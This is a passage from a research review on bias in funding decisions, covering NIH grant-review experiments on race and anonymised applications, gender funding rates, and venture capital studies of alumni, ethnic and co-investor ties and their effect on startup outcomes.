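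The main test, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether hiding identities affected Black and matched white applicants differently. It gave a p-value of 0.17, so if hiding identities affected both groups equally, a difference at least this large would still turn up about one time in six. The same test with randomly chosen white applicants was statistically significant, but the researchers hadn't registered that one. They argue that the pattern was similar in both comparisons, and that this matters more than which side of the significance threshold each result fell on. The study was also rather small, with a 70% chance of detecting an effect about twice the size of the one it found. The results suggest that hiding identities narrows the gap, but they don't establish it.

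The matched white applicants scored better than the Black applicants even with names showing, although NIH's original reviewers had scored the two groups equally. This is most likely because the researchers had to pick white applicants with below-average scores to match the Black applicants. Some of those white applicants had scored poorly only because their reviewers were unusually harsh, so they tended to score better with new reviewers.

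Nakamura and colleagues give two explanations for why white scientists' scores got worse. One is a halo effect, in which reviewers score a proposal higher because they have a good general impression of the applicant or the institution. The other is that hiding names damaged the proposals. A leading expert in some technique might have left out details of the method, expecting reviewers to recognise the name. This would hurt senior scientists most, and more of them are white. A change caused by removing halos should last as long as names stay hidden, while one caused by missing details should fade once applicants know that reviewers won't see their names and write accordingly. The experiment can't settle which explanation is right, because all the applicants wrote their proposals expecting reviewers to know who they were.

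Even with identities hidden, reviewers correctly named the scientist or research group for 19% of Black applicants, 19% of white applicants matched to them by career stage and type of institution, and 27% of randomly chosen white applicants. The randomly chosen group was easier to recognise, probably because its members were more established.

The two experiments removed different information, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. Forscher and colleagues changed the name but left the institution and most of the CV in place, while Nakamura and colleagues hid all three. If reviewers respond more to reputation and prestige than to race, changing a name should have little effect, and hiding everything should hurt the applicants with the best reputations. Both sets of results fit this explanation. The exam graders in the earlier experiment likewise favoured their own nationality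 without marking others down. Nobody in NIH's experiment checked how the projects turned out, so it can't show whether white scientists deserved the advantage they lost.

### The 2025 scoring reform

In January 2025, NIH replaced the numerical scores for investigators and environment with a judgement of whether each is appropriate, hoping to reduce the influence of reputation. Prakash and colleagues tested how this might affect the racial gap by converting old scores into the new form. In one version, they counted an investigator score of 3 or better as appropriate and anything worse as a gap. They also tried other cutoffs, and two assumptions about how reviewers arrive at an overall score.

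The gap in discussion rates barely changed in the most realistic versions. With a cutoff of 2 for investigators, it grew under one of the two assumptions, because most white scientists had scored 1 or 2, while far fewer Black scientists had.

Estimates by Erosheva and colleagues help explain why the reform may have so little effect. A one-point worse score for approach was associated with an overall score about 0.6 points worse, compared with 0.06 points for investigators and 0.02 for environment. NIH simplified the two scores that were least associated with the overall score. Reviewers still see who is applying, and a good reputation can still raise the scores for approach and significance.

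This was a thought experiment with old data, and reviewers may behave differently under the new rules. NIH committees also now discuss about a third of applications instead of half, which could matter more. Suppose that preliminary scores follow a bell curve in both groups, with the same spread and the same gap as in 2014–2016. If committees discussed 35% of white scientists' applications, they would discuss about 24% of Black scientists'. A Black scientist's chance of discussion would fall from 78% of a white scientist's to 69%, even though reviewers were no more biased than before. The effect on awards may be smaller, since institutes can now fund some applications that committees haven't discussed.

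### Equal funding rates for men and women

In fiscal year 2023, 29.7% of men and 29.8% of women who applied to NIH for a new research project grant won at least one. More men than women received grants (6,983 versus 4,406) because more men applied (23,484 versus 14,782). The funding rate counts only applicants, so it can be equal even if something discourages women from applying.

To compare men and women who could all have applied for an R01 or similar grant, Lauer and Roychowdhury studied scientists who had won a K award, an NIH grant that helps early-career scientists become independent researchers. Later, the men were more likely than the women to apply for an R01 or similar grant, and more likely to win one. Everyone in the group had already passed an NIH review, so a lack of basic training is unlikely to explain these differences. The women may have had less support from their institutions,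 left research more often, or waited longer before applying, but we can't tell which from the figures.

Women who applied in 2023 submitted slightly fewer proposals each than men (1.5 against 1.7) and were more often early in their careers. After adjustment for such differences, their odds of winning were about 10% higher than men's. Women may have applied only when they had a strong proposal, or reviewers may have been slightly more generous to them. Women and men succeeded at about the same rate when they applied to renew an existing grant (43.1% against 42.6%), though earlier researchers had found women less successful at this. Only 30% of the people seeking renewals were women.

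Equal funding rates can also hide differences in how many grants each winner holds. Nguyen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023), in *Gender, Racial, and Ethnic and Inequities*, studied scientists who held three or more NIH research grants at once, a group that tripled in size between 1991 and 2020. Women and Black scientists were underrepresented in this group, even after adjustment for career stage and type of degree. Averages for all women can also hide racial differences. Hoppe and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Black and Asian American women were less likely to win R01s.

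Not every funder has reached equal rates. In the Swedish competition that Wennerås and Wold studied in the 1990s, reviewers rated women below equally productive men. At the European Research Council, reviewers still give slightly higher scores to applicants of their own gender. Burns, Straus and colleagues (2019) write in *Gender differences in grant and personnel award funding rates* that women are generally less likely than men to receive research funding. They examined 55,700 grant applications to the Canadian Institutes of Health Research over 15 years. They analyzed each of its 13 institutes separately, which is useful because an overall rate can look equal when women do worse in some fields and better in others.

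### Could networks explain the racial gap?

None of these studies recorded whether reviewers knew the applicants, so any role for networks has to be inferred. The simplest explanation of this kind is that reviewers favour applicants of their own race. Hoppe and colleagues report that 2.4% of reviewers in 2011–2015 were Black, close to the Black share of applicants. With three reviewers per application, a Black scientist would have had about a 7% chance of getting at least one Black reviewer, while most white scientists would have had several white ones. If reviewers of every race slightly favoured their own group, nearly all of the benefit would go to the larger groups.

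But white male reviewers in the name-changing experiment did not favour white men. Women who apply to NIH are also as likely as men to win funding. If reviewers favoured people like themselves, women should do worse, assuming NIH's reviewers are mostly men, as about three quarters of those in the experiment were. A general preference for similar people is therefore a poor explanation for the racial gap.

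Professional contacts are a more plausible explanation for the racial gap. Ginther and colleagues found in 2018 that Black applicants had fewer co-authors, and that scientists who had served on an NIH review committee were about 9 percentage points more likely to win an R01. Committee members meet other reviewers and learn what a winning proposal looks like, though NIH also presumably invites successful scientists to serve. A smaller network could also hold back a scientist's publications, since collaborators bring ideas, co-write papers and cite each other's work. However, when the researchers adjusted for how highly cited an applicant's main co-authors were, the racial gap didn't shrink. They didn't test whether ties to reviewers explained the gap.

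Li estimates that an applicant's chance of funding rises by 2.2% for each additional standing committee member who had cited the applicant. In 2014–2016, an application from a white scientist was 1.8 times as likely to win as one from a Black scientist. By a rough calculation from Li's estimate, citation ties alone would produce that difference only if the white scientist had ties to about 27 more standing members, nearly all the standing members of even a large committee. Li's method may understate the effect of ties, and friendship may matter more than citations. But even if the true effect were several times larger, ties to reviewers would leave much of the gap unexplained. If networks are a major cause, they probably have most of their effect years earlier, when supervisors and collaborators help a young scientist choose a topic, publish in a good journal and find a well-funded post.

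## Do investors do better with founders of the same ethnicity or university?

NIH's records don't show whether a reviewer knows an applicant. Venture capital databases give slightly better evidence of personal ties, because they name the people on both sides of each deal. Researchers can look up where each person studied, or guess their ethnicity from their name, and then see which companies later went public.

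Investors seem to do better with founders from their own university. Two large US studies reached opposite conclusions about shared ethnicity.

### How often investors back fellow alumni

Garfinkel and colleagues studied about 29,000 US deals from 2000 to 2020. In 37% of them, a partner at the lead investor had attended the same university as one of the founders. The share varies a lot between universities. Of the deals where an investor had a Harvard degree, 45% also had a Harvard founder, compared with 20% for MIT.

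Some of these matches would happen by chance, because a few universities produce many of the investors and many of the founders. To measure the rest, researchers need to know which other startups each investor could have funded. The database doesn't record the pitches that investors rejected, so Garfinkel and colleagues assumed that an investor also considered every other startup that raised money in the same state, industry and year, and at the same stage. In 2010, for example, True Ventures led an early round for Duo Security, an information technology company in Michigan. Two other Michigan companies in that sector, GamerSaloon and Local Orbit, raised early rounds from other investors that year, so the study treats them as companies True Ventures could have funded.

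Each investor's list has nearly 50 alternative startups for each real deal, so a startup on the list has about a 2% chance of being the one the investor funds. Sharing a university with the investor raised that chance by 0.22 percentage points, or about a tenth. This estimate compares startups on the same investor's list and adjusts for distance, the selectivity of the founders' universities and other differences.

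In their February 2025 draft, Garfinkel and colleagues report that the investor and founder shared a university in 37% of real deals, compared with 33% of the deals investors could have made. If a shared university makes a deal only a tenth more likely, about nine in ten deals between fellow alumni would have happened without any preference for alumni. Most of the high share of alumni deals therefore looks like baseline homophily, because investors and founders in the same place and industry tend to come from the same universities. Garfinkel and colleagues instead attribute it to investors favouring their own universities.

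The true effect may be larger than a tenth, though, because the estimate adjusts for whether the investor had funded the company before, and a shared university may have led to that earlier deal. When Garfinkel and colleagues looked only at startups' first deals, a tie raised the chance of investment by about a sixth. These comparisons also include only startups that found an investor. In a separate check, the researchers compared funded startups with similar companies on LinkedIn that had no venture capital, and a tie raised the chance of funding by about a third. However, some of the unfunded companies may never have wanted venture capital, and the researchers had few other facts about the companies to adjust for.

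University ties had more effect on investment when the investor and founder were more likely to have met. The effect nearly doubled if they had been at the university at the same time, and most of it came from pairs who had attended the same school within the university, such as its business school. The effect was weaker for founders from very selective universities. This fits the information explanation, because an investor needs private knowledge less when the founder's degree is already impressive.

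### What happens when a partner leaves

Garfinkel and colleagues found that after a partner left a venture capital firm, the firm's yearly chance of backing a startup from that partner's university fell by 2.8 percentage points compared with similar firms. This is a 68% drop relative to the average chance of about 4%. The decline lasted at least three years, and there was no sign of it before the partner left.

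The fall was 3.7 points when the partner had died, retired or left the industry, so it doesn't seem to be caused by partners leaving because their university had stopped producing good startups. Firms' investment in a partner's university also rose by 7.2 points after they hired the partner, but it was already growing before then, and they may have chosen the partner for that reason.

The 68% figure may overstate how much depends on one person's contacts. A firm that loses a partner may make fewer investments of every kind, and the drop would be largest at universities where it used to invest often. The February draft instead measured the share of a firm's investments that went to each university, which this problem affects less. Partners' universities received 2.9 percentage points more of a firm's investments than other universities, and this extra share shrank by about 0.7 points, or roughly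 a quarter, after the partner left. The rest may have persisted because the remaining partners kept some of the contacts or had attended the same university.

### Do alumni deals turn out better?

When an investor and a founder went to the same university, the startup raised 18% more money, or about $3 million extra on an average deal. This is weak evidence about motives, since an investor might give more to a founder she knows to be good or to one she simply likes.

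Garfinkel and colleagues checked which companies that had received investments by 2016 had gone public by June 2021. Within the same investor's portfolio, companies with an alumni tie to the investor were about 2.6 percentage points more likely to have gone public. The average IPO rate was 7.4%. If investors had merely lowered their standards for fellow alumni, these companies should have done worse.

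The investors may have chosen better companies or helped them more afterwards. When the partner from the founder's university left the venture capital firm after investing, the company's chance of an IPO did not drop significantly, so Garfinkel and colleagues concluded that the partner contributed mainly by choosing the company.

This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that partners help the companies they fund. A partner may do the most useful work in the first months and leave later. When one partner leaves, the founder still has her other fellow alumni, some of whom work at other venture capital firms and may fund her next round. Most companies have to raise money several times before an IPO, so founders with good networks could go public more often even if their companies were no better to begin with. Garfinkel and colleagues adjusted for the size of the deal they were studying,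 but not for what the company raised later.

The draft's detailed results also cast doubt on how much investors learn from knowing founders personally. Investors were keener to fund founders who had overlapped with them at university, and gave them more money, but those companies were no more likely to go public than companies with other alumni ties. If the investors' advantage came from knowing founders personally, these deals should have been the best. Perhaps the investors did know more about these founders but also held them to a lower standard, so the two effects cancelled out.

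The IPO advantage appeared only in deals where the investor and founder had both taken an MBA at the same university. These made up about five in six of the alumni deals, and the rest were too few for a precise estimate. Investors may learn more from knowing what a programme's graduates are like, or whom to ask about them, than from having met a founder.

### The test that the published paper leaves out

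Alumni deals could do well on average even if investors held the weakest ones to a lower standard. Garfinkel and colleagues tested for this in their February draft by using changes in the supply of money to study marginal investments. When more money was available in an industry, the extra funding raised the chance of an IPO more for startups with alumni ties than for those without, which suggests that investors were not holding fellow alumni to a lower standard.

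However, an industry tends to attract more money when its companies are doing well and stock investors are eager to buy their shares, so what looks like the effect of extra funding could be the effect of a boom. The estimates also look too large. They imply that doubling the size of a deal would raise the chance of an IPO by about 13 percentage points for startups with alumni ties and 8 points for others, but only about 7% of investments led to an IPO.

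The article Garfinkel and colleagues published in October 2025 does not include the test, so its evidence against favouritism rests on average results. Those results make it unlikely that investors lose money overall by backing fellow alumni, but some of the weakest alumni deals could still be favours.

### Shared ethnicity and worse results

*Ethnic Matching in the U.S. Venture Capital Market* (Bengtsson and Hsu, 2015) studied 9,079 investor-company pairs among 3,125 startups and 966 venture capital firms. It used surnames to identify eight minority groups, including Indian, Chinese, Jewish and Hispanic people. It left out broad groups such as people of British descent, whose shared ancestry rarely connects them. Investor and founder shared an ethnicity in about 5% of pairs.

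According to their August 2012 draft, 15% of the companies had an Indian founder when the venture capital firm had an Indian partner, compared with 8% when it did not. For Chinese founders, the figures were 10% and 5%. Investors were about 14% more likely to choose a startup with a founder of their own ethnicity than other startups that raised money in the same month, industry and state. A shared university had a similar effect.

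After choosing a company, investors were also more deeply involved if they shared a founder's ethnicity:

| | Same ethnicity | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Investor took a board seat | 74% | 58% |
| Investor joined the first funding round | 54% | 44% |
| Average total investment | $12 million | $8.9 million |
| Average value placed on the company | $70 million | $58 million |

The contracts also gave these investors fewer protections in case the company did badly.

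Bengtsson and Hsu looked at investments made before 2003 and checked which companies had gone public by 2009. About 17% had, but companies with an investor of the founder's ethnicity were 5 to 6 percentage points less likely to have done so. The gap was 7 to 9 points when that investor had a board seat. It remained when they compared companies funded by the same investment firm, so a tendency of weaker firms to invest this way can't explain it.

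When acquisitions also counted as successes, the gap was near zero in the full sample but still 8 to 11 points for companies where the investor had a board seat.

Investors may have been too confident that they could judge founders of their own ethnicity, or felt pressure from their community to support them. They may also have supervised these founders less strictly. Bengtsson and Hsu say they can't separate poor selection from poor supervision, but they suggest both in the published abstract. *Ethnic Ties in US Venture Capital Stage Financing* also links the trust that comes with shared ethnicity to bad investment performance.

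A lower IPO rate doesn't prove that these investors made a mistake, because they may have spent less time finding the companies and negotiating with them, which would leave more time for other investments. But they also paid higher prices, which suggests that they did make one. On the averages in the table, an investor who put in $5 million would get 6.7% of a company whose founder shared her ethnicity and 7.9% of one whose founder didn't. Even if both companies were equally likely to succeed and sold for the same amount, she would receive about 15% less from the first. The comparison is rough because companies report these values themselves and the more expensive ones may have been further along.

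### Shared ethnicity and better results

*Does Social Proximity Enhance Business Partnerships?* found that investors accepted weaker-looking startups from people of their own ethnicity, but that these startups did better. Tumlinson and Hegde (2016) summarise their results in *Does Social Proximity Enhance Business Relationships?* They inferred the ethnicity of about 22,000 US venture capitalists and 85,000 startup executives from their first names and surnames. Their data cover nearly all venture-backed deals in the US from 1991 to 2010, with 2,687 venture capital firms and 11,235 startups.

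Each additional investor-executive pair with the same ethnicity raised the chance of a deal by 0.04 percentage points, an increase of about 16% over the average of 0.25%. The effect appeared only in fairly distinct groups, such as Indian, Chinese, Jewish or southern European people. Investors with English or Irish names, for instance, showed no clear preference for founders with similar names.

Tumlinson and Hegde explain this with a model in which investors care only about money. An investor who understands a founder better can trust a good impression more. In the earlier example based on Phelps's formula, a funder who required an estimated quality of at least 60 would accept an alumna who looked like a 62.5, but an outsider would have to look like a 70. The investor may also expect to work better with the founder after the deal, so she might accept an even weaker impression. For both reasons,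 she would accept weaker-looking founders of her own ethnicity without expecting less of them.

The study used a company's stage as a substitute for investors' impressions, which couldn't be observed. Of startups receiving their first round of funding, 7.7% went public, compared with 12.2% of those receiving their fourth. Shared ethnicity had its largest effect on first-round deals, a smaller one in the second and third rounds, and no clear effect in the fourth. Startups with an investor of the same ethnicity also received their first funding earlier, an average of 901 days after founding, compared with 985 for the rest.

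This is weak evidence that investors accept lower quality. A young company is riskier but also cheaper, so it may be just as good an investment. The effects of being nearby and of specialising in the same industry also shrank by similar proportions in later rounds. All of these effects may have shrunk simply because new matches between investors and companies are rarer in later rounds.

Each additional pair with the same ethnicity was associated with a 3.1-percentage-point higher chance that the company would go public or be acquired. When Tumlinson and Hegde compared companies backed by the same venture capital firm, the difference was 2.5 points.

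Testing whether investors had picked better companies or helped them more required ties unrelated to a company's quality. One method used the average rate of shared ethnicity between founders and investors among deals in the same state, industry and year. An Indian founder in a place where many investors are Indian is more likely to get an Indian investor, whether or not her company is good. If companies in such places do better, the tie has probably helped them.

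This method and a related one gave estimates of 12 to 17 percentage points, about five to seven times the estimate from a simple comparison of companies within a firm's portfolio. Tumlinson and Hegde conclude that investors who share the founders' ethnicity improve companies a great deal after investing, mainly through better communication. On this view, the simple comparison understates the benefit because those companies were weaker at the start.

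The method works only if places with many such ties have no other advantages. That is doubtful, because Silicon Valley has many Indian and Chinese founders and investors, and startups there also have experienced staff and buyers nearby. The large estimates could partly reflect these advantages, so it is uncertain how much investors helped, even if the simple comparison is right.

### Why the two studies disagree

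Bengtsson and Hsu list several differences between the studies, including that Tumlinson and Hegde covered more ethnic groups and only included investments where the venture capital firm took a board seat. But neither of these differences explains the opposite results very well. Tumlinson and Hegde found better performance specifically for the distinct groups, most of which Bengtsson and Hsu also studied. And Bengtsson and Hsu's results were worse when the investor had a board seat.

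A more promising explanation is that Bengtsson and Hsu counted only founders, while Tumlinson and Hegde also counted executives who joined later. Investors often help their companies hire and may recommend people from their own community, and a company that is doing well can hire more of them. In that case, success would lead to shared ethnicity, not the other way round. Tumlinson and Hegde adjusted for the number of executives, which deals with part of this problem, but doesn't account for investors being more willing to place their contacts in companies that are already succeeding.

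The two studies also measured success differently. Bengtsson and Hsu's clearest result was for IPOs, while Tumlinson and Hegde counted any IPO or acquisition. Many acquisitions are disguised failures, according to investors in the survey quoted earlier. Garfinkel and colleagues avoided this problem by counting an acquisition only if the price was at least twice what investors had put in, and found a weaker benefit of alumni ties for acquisitions than for IPOs.

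Bengtsson and Hsu adjusted for the value investors placed on each company. Many companies didn't report this, so they had to drop about a quarter of the investments they could have followed. If the missing companies differed from the rest, the result may not apply to them.

Surnames are also an imperfect guide to ethnicity in both studies. Some people have a spouse's or a distant ancestor's name, and two people with Chinese names may have no language or acquaintance in common. These random mistakes usually make a real effect, good or bad, look smaller, so they can't explain why one study found a benefit and the other a harm.

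Sharing an investor's ethnicity clearly helps a founder, but it is unclear whether investors gain from it. The case that investors gain from university ties is stronger, partly because the departures of partners give independent evidence that these ties matter. People who took the same MBA also share something more relevant to running a company than an ethnic background. But the university result has not been tested as severely as the ethnicity result, because no comparable pair of studies has examined it with opposite methods.

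### Founders without ties

Even if investors choose well among the people they know, they may never consider founders outside their networks. Garfinkel and colleagues examined about 71,500 startups, including many that never raised venture capital. About 23% raised some in the year they were founded or the following one. When alumni of a founder's university led ten percentage points more of the deals in the founder's industry, the founder's chance of raising venture capital in that period was about 2 points higher, or 0.9 points higher after adjusting for the university's size and selectivity.

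This link weakened by about two-thirds for startups founded in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic stopped many alumni events. Meeting in person may therefore be important to how alumni networks work. But the estimate is imprecise, and the pandemic changed much else about how startups raised money.

Access to these networks partly depends on family. Some US universities favour applicants whose relatives attended, known as legacy admissions. Founders from these universities were more than twice as likely as other founders to have an investor from their own university, and this held when Garfinkel and colleagues compared universities with similar test scores. At legacy universities, 20% of students were the first in their family to attend college, compared with 30% elsewhere, and students' families earned 28% more on average. Black and Hispanic students made up 19% of students at legacy universities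 and 22% elsewhere.

Startups from the two kinds of university went public at nearly the same rate. Garfinkel and colleagues take this as evidence that investors aren't doing favours for founders from legacy universities, because favours would lead to worse companies. But this comparison could easily miss a small effect. In their draft, alumni ties were about 30 percentage points more common among founders from legacy universities. If each tie raised the chance of an IPO by 2.7 points, as the draft estimated, the overall IPO rate for startups from those universities would be only about 0.8 points higher. A similarly small loss from favouritism would be just as hard to detect.

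Investors may do equally well with outsiders if they look harder for them. *Does Social Similarity Pay Off?* (Claes and Vissa, 2020) studied Indian investors and founders who came from the same region or caste. In *Are Venture Capitalists Hopelessly Biased or Deceptively Rational?*, an article about this research, they write that the extra effort of finding outstanding people in marginalised groups can pay off as much as close relationships with similar founders. If so, a funder who stays within her network mainly saves search effort and doesn't necessarily get better projects.

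Garfinkel and colleagues cite a 2017 randomised field experiment by Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, which suggests that information about the founding team is perhaps the most important factor in attracting investors. A founder with an impressive record can therefore make up for some of her lack of contacts once she reaches an investor. This helps a talented founder less if her record is short because nobody has funded her yet.

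Marginal Revolution's *Lookism and VC* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a paper on whether investors prefer founders who look like them. In early-stage deals from 2010 to 2020, closer facial resemblance raised the chance of a match by 3.2 percentage points, after adjustment for race, gender and age. Companies whose founders resembled their investors had 7% lower exit rates. Investors probably can't learn much about a founder's ability from facial resemblance, so this preference looks more like favouritism, possibly unconscious, than a use of information.

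When somebody outside the venture capital firm selected the startups for it to consider, investors still preferred founders of similar demographic backgrounds, but the effect of facial resemblance disappeared. Having outsiders choose the candidates may therefore stop investors from dismissing people on a first impression.

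## What happens when the decision-makers resemble each other

Decision-makers have ties to one another as well as to applicants, because investors choose whom to invest with. In *The Cost of Friendship*, Gompers and colleagues studied 3,510 venture capitalists who invested in 11,895 companies between 1975 and 2003. Investors preferred partners with backgrounds like their own, and the companies they backed with such partners were less likely to go public.

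The paper gives the example of Mr. A, a Jewish investor who had studied at MIT. Five of his 14 joint investments were with other Jewish investors, and none of those companies went public, while four of the other nine did. This proves little on its own, because there is about a one in eight chance that all four successes would fall among those nine by luck. The researchers therefore compared thousands of pairs.

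### Shared ability and shared background

Two investors may resemble each other because both are good at their jobs. To separate ability from background, Gompers and colleagues checked which traits predicted an individual investor's success. A degree from a top university raised the chance that an investment led to an IPO by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 17.7%. Ethnicity and gender made no reliable difference. The researchers therefore count it as shared ability when both investors have degrees from top universities, and as shared background when both belong to the same ethnic minority, attended the same university or previously worked for the same employer.

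They then compared 17,473 pairs of investors from different firms who were investing together for the first time with 50,000 hypothetical pairs. Each hypothetical pair matched the investor who started one of the deals with another who had invested in the same industry at about the same time, but the two had never invested together.

| What the two investors share | Chance of investing together | Chance that the company goes public |
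|---|---|---|
| Both have top degrees | +8.5% | +11%, compared with one top degree |
| Any degree from the same university | +20.5% | −7%, possibly due to chance |
| Same undergraduate college | +42.5% | −22% |
| Same ethnic minority | +22.8% | −25% |
| Same former employer | +64% | −18% |

These figures come from the 2012 draft and are proportional changes. On average, 21% of the pairs' investments led to an IPO, so a 25% fall means a drop of about five percentage points. The figures for investing together are useful mainly for ranking the ties, because their size depends on how many hypothetical pairs the researchers chose to include.

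The harm came from pairing two investors of the same ethnicity, not from either investor's ethnicity alone. Pairs with one East Asian investor did about as well as other pairs, but when both were East Asian, the chance of an IPO was 63% lower. Pairs with similar backgrounds also went on to invest together more often, but pairs in which both investors had top degrees did not.

Gompers and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the journal version, published in 2016, and added that the harm was greatest in early-stage investments. The Irish Times' *Diversity in the workplace delivers for the bottom line* (2022) gives later figures from Gompers, which count acquisitions as well as IPOs. Success was 11.5% lower when the partners had a shared educational background and 26.4% to 32.2% lower when they shared an ethnicity. The result for ethnicity has therefore held up better than the draft's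 result for undergraduate colleges.

The draft's comparison of pairs doesn't adjust for each investor's track record, although past success predicted future success. If weaker investors rely more on old friends, some of the apparent harm from friendship comes from their being weaker investors.

### Worse deals or worse decisions afterwards?

Investors who are friends may accept a weaker company because they enjoy working together, or an investor with a doubtful deal may find that only a friend will join it. In both cases the harm comes from the choice of company. Friends may instead choose well but then make worse decisions about strategy or about replacing the chief executive, because neither challenges the other.

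To separate these possibilities, Gompers and colleagues adjusted for four facts known at the time of investment: whether the founder had started a venture-backed company before, the company's stage, the funding round and the amount of press coverage. The estimated harm shrank by 17%. They attribute the other 83% to what investors did after investing.

The 83% figure probably overstates the role of decisions made after investing, because the database leaves out what investors learn from seeing the product, talking to customers and calling references. If two friends ignored a bad reference, the mistake would count towards the 83%, even though they made it before investing.

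Another test used the similarity between the two firms' other employees, who had no part in the deal. Firms tend to hire people like those they already have, so this similarity predicts whether the two investors are alike, but it shouldn't affect the quality of the particular company. The estimated harm became about five times as large. It implies that one more shared trait would cut a company's chance of an IPO by about 12 percentage points, from an average of 21%, which is hard to believe. Two firms full of similar people may also hear about the same deals or have the same blind spots, which would distort the estimate. When Tumlinson and Hegde used a related method on ties between investors and founders, their estimates also became several times larger, but they showed a benefit instead of a harm.

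The researchers also found that shared background did most harm to companies that had looked promising. They take this as evidence against selection, since these pairs had apparently picked good companies and still done badly. But promising companies went public about 15 percentage points more often than the rest, so the same proportional drop in that rate would be at least twice as many points for them. When the researchers judged promise by any one of the four facts, the harm to promising companies was about two to three times as large, roughly what a proportional drop would produce. Nearly all the harm was among promising companies only when the researchers used all four facts together.

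Some of the harm therefore probably comes after the investment, but the 83% figure is more precise than the evidence supports. The timing matters for grants because a committee that disbands after awarding money makes few later decisions. If Gompers and colleagues are right about the timing, similarity among that committee's members would do much less harm than similarity between two investors who sit on a company's board for years.

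### Why ties to founders may help when ties between investors hurt

Garfinkel and colleagues found that investors do better with founders from their own university, and they note that this contrasts with these results. A possible explanation is that a judge can learn more about an applicant through a tie to them, but judges with ties to each other can be less independent as checks on each other's decisions.

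Suppose 20 out of 100 companies are good. Two investors must both approve a deal, and each approves 80% of good companies and 30% of bad ones. If they make their mistakes independently, they fund about 13 good companies and 7 bad ones, so 64% of their choices are good. If they think so alike that they always agree, the second investor catches none of the first one's mistakes. They then fund 16 good companies and 24 bad ones, so only 40% of their choices are good.

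Now suppose the investors think independently, but one of them knows the founders and approves only 15% of bad companies. They fund about 13 good companies and four bad ones, so 78% are good. In this example, the investors choose better when one of them knows the founders and worse when they think alike.

Some evidence fits this explanation. *The Cost of Friendship* found that investors who used to work for the same employer did worse together, but *Essays on entrepreneurial finance and venture capital* found that startups did better than their peers when they raised money from a venture capital firm where a founder had worked. Garfinkel and colleagues also cite studies in which shared schooling improved mutual fund managers' investments, analysts' stock recommendations and banks' loans.

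Companies did not do significantly worse when the investor from the founder's university left after the deal, so that tie may have helped mainly in choosing which companies to fund. This fits the same explanation, because information about a founder is most useful before investing, while an independent colleague remains useful for later decisions.

The two university results conflict less than they seem to, however. Garfinkel and colleagues found an advantage when investors and founders had taken an MBA at the same university. Among co-investors, sharing a business school made no difference to success, but sharing an undergraduate college lowered it. The comparison between MBA ties still suggests that it matters whom the tie connects, but it's weaker evidence that similarity between judges is harmful.

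Ties to applicants don't always help, either. Bengtsson and Hsu found worse results when investor and founder shared an ethnicity. Hjort, Song and Yenkey (2025), in *Ethnic Investing and the Value of Firms*, found that investors on Kenya's stock exchange invested more in a firm when people of their own ethnicity ran it, and earned lower risk-adjusted returns on those investments. *Navigating Investment Decisions with Social Connectedness* (2021) reports that venture capital firms invest more in regions where they have stronger social connections, and that these connections make a successful exit less likely. The paper attributes this to trust, which encourages investors to take more risks. As with grant reviewers, a tie to an applicant probably helps only if it brings relevant knowledge.

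The idea that similar investors fail to check each other is still a conjecture. Gompers and colleagues had no records of board meetings, so they inferred poor decisions from poor results. The Diversity Project's *Cognitive Diversity in Asset Management* (2025) suggests that colleagues with strong ties may instead debate more freely, because they know the relationship will survive a disagreement. A direct test would measure both the investors' similarity and the strength of their ties in the same deals, and record who objected to what.

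### Venture capital firms that hired more women

Comparing mixed firms with uniform ones can mislead, because successful firms may find it easier to hire whomever they want. Calder-Wang and Gompers (2021), in *And the children shall lead*, avoided this problem by using the sex of venture capitalists' children, which is determined by chance. They collected data on the children of 1,310 partners at 301 firms.

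When a firm's senior partners each had one more daughter and one fewer son, the chance that a new hire was a woman rose by 4.4 percentage points, from an average of 9.9%. Whether junior partners, who have less say in hiring, had sons or daughters made no difference.

Firms whose partners had more daughters also had a higher share of successful deals, meaning those that ended in an IPO or a sale for more than investors had put in. If this was only because they hired more women, then raising women's share of hires from 10% to 15% increased the success rate by 4.7 percentage points, from an average of 27.3%.

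This estimate seems too large. The average firm in the sample had about seven partners, so replacing one man with a woman would raise women's share by about 14 percentage points. By this estimate, that would lift the firm's success rate from about 27% to 41%. Daughters may also have affected their parents' investing in other ways. Calder-Wang and Gompers tested several possibilities, including whether these partners backed different founders, but say they can't rule out every alternative.

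Even if hiring women improved the firms' results, different points of view may not explain why. A firm that stops overlooking women has more candidates to choose from and may hire better people. The women and men in the sample had almost identical individual success rates. This makes it unlikely that the women were better investors, but it doesn't show that mixed groups argued more or caught more mistakes.

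### Startup teams that a computer assigned

An experiment at Harvard Business School points partly the other way. First-year students were required to start companies in teams of about six, and outside investors and entrepreneurs judged the results. A computer assigned the teams for the class of 2013, while the next three classes chose their own. *Diversity and Performance in Entrepreneurial Teams* (Calder-Wang, Gompers and Huang, 2024) measured a team's ethnic diversity as the share of all possible pairs of members who came from different ethnic groups or, for international students, different regions of the world.

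Among the assigned teams, a one-standard-deviation increase in ethnic diversity lowered a team's ranking by nine percentile points. The drop was about 60% smaller when students chose their own teams. Calder-Wang and colleagues suggest that people who choose each other across ethnic lines often have something else in common, such as career plans, which makes it easier to work together.

They argue that this may explain why experiments tend to find that diversity does harm, while studies of investors who choose their own partners find that it helps. But free choice only reduced the harm in the student teams, so something else must explain why mixed pairs of investors did better.

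The difference may arise because founders have to build something together, often quickly, so easy communication is valuable. Investors and grant reviewers mostly judge other people's plans, so it is more useful for them to notice what a colleague missed.

It may also matter whether a group needs to avoid failure or to produce a rare success. In an earlier paper on the same course, *Homophily in Entrepreneurial Team Formation* (2017), Gompers, Huang and Wang found that ethnic similarity lifted the weakest teams to the middle of the ranking but did not produce more top teams. Venture capital firms make most of their profit from a few companies, so avoiding mediocre results is worth less to them than finding one more outstanding company.

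The course also offers some evidence about ties between a team and the person guiding it. In a 2021 version of their study, Calder-Wang and colleagues found that teams with more women did substantially better when the faculty member leading their section was a woman. Like an investor, the faculty member is outside the team but can help it.

### Do similar grant reviewers agree more?

If reviewers favour applicants like themselves, similar reviewers should favour the same applicants and so agree more often. In *Registered report protocol*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2025) plan to test this with 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. They will measure how far each reviewer's score is from the application's average, and they predict that reviewers of the same gender and similar age will agree more. They wrote the protocol before analysing the data, so it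 reports no results. They describe earlier findings as mixed. Editors of the Frontiers journals tended to appoint reviewers of their own gender, but that shows little about how reviewers score applications. Data from the Australian Research Council showed no sign that reviewers favoured applicants who resembled them in gender, age or academic title.

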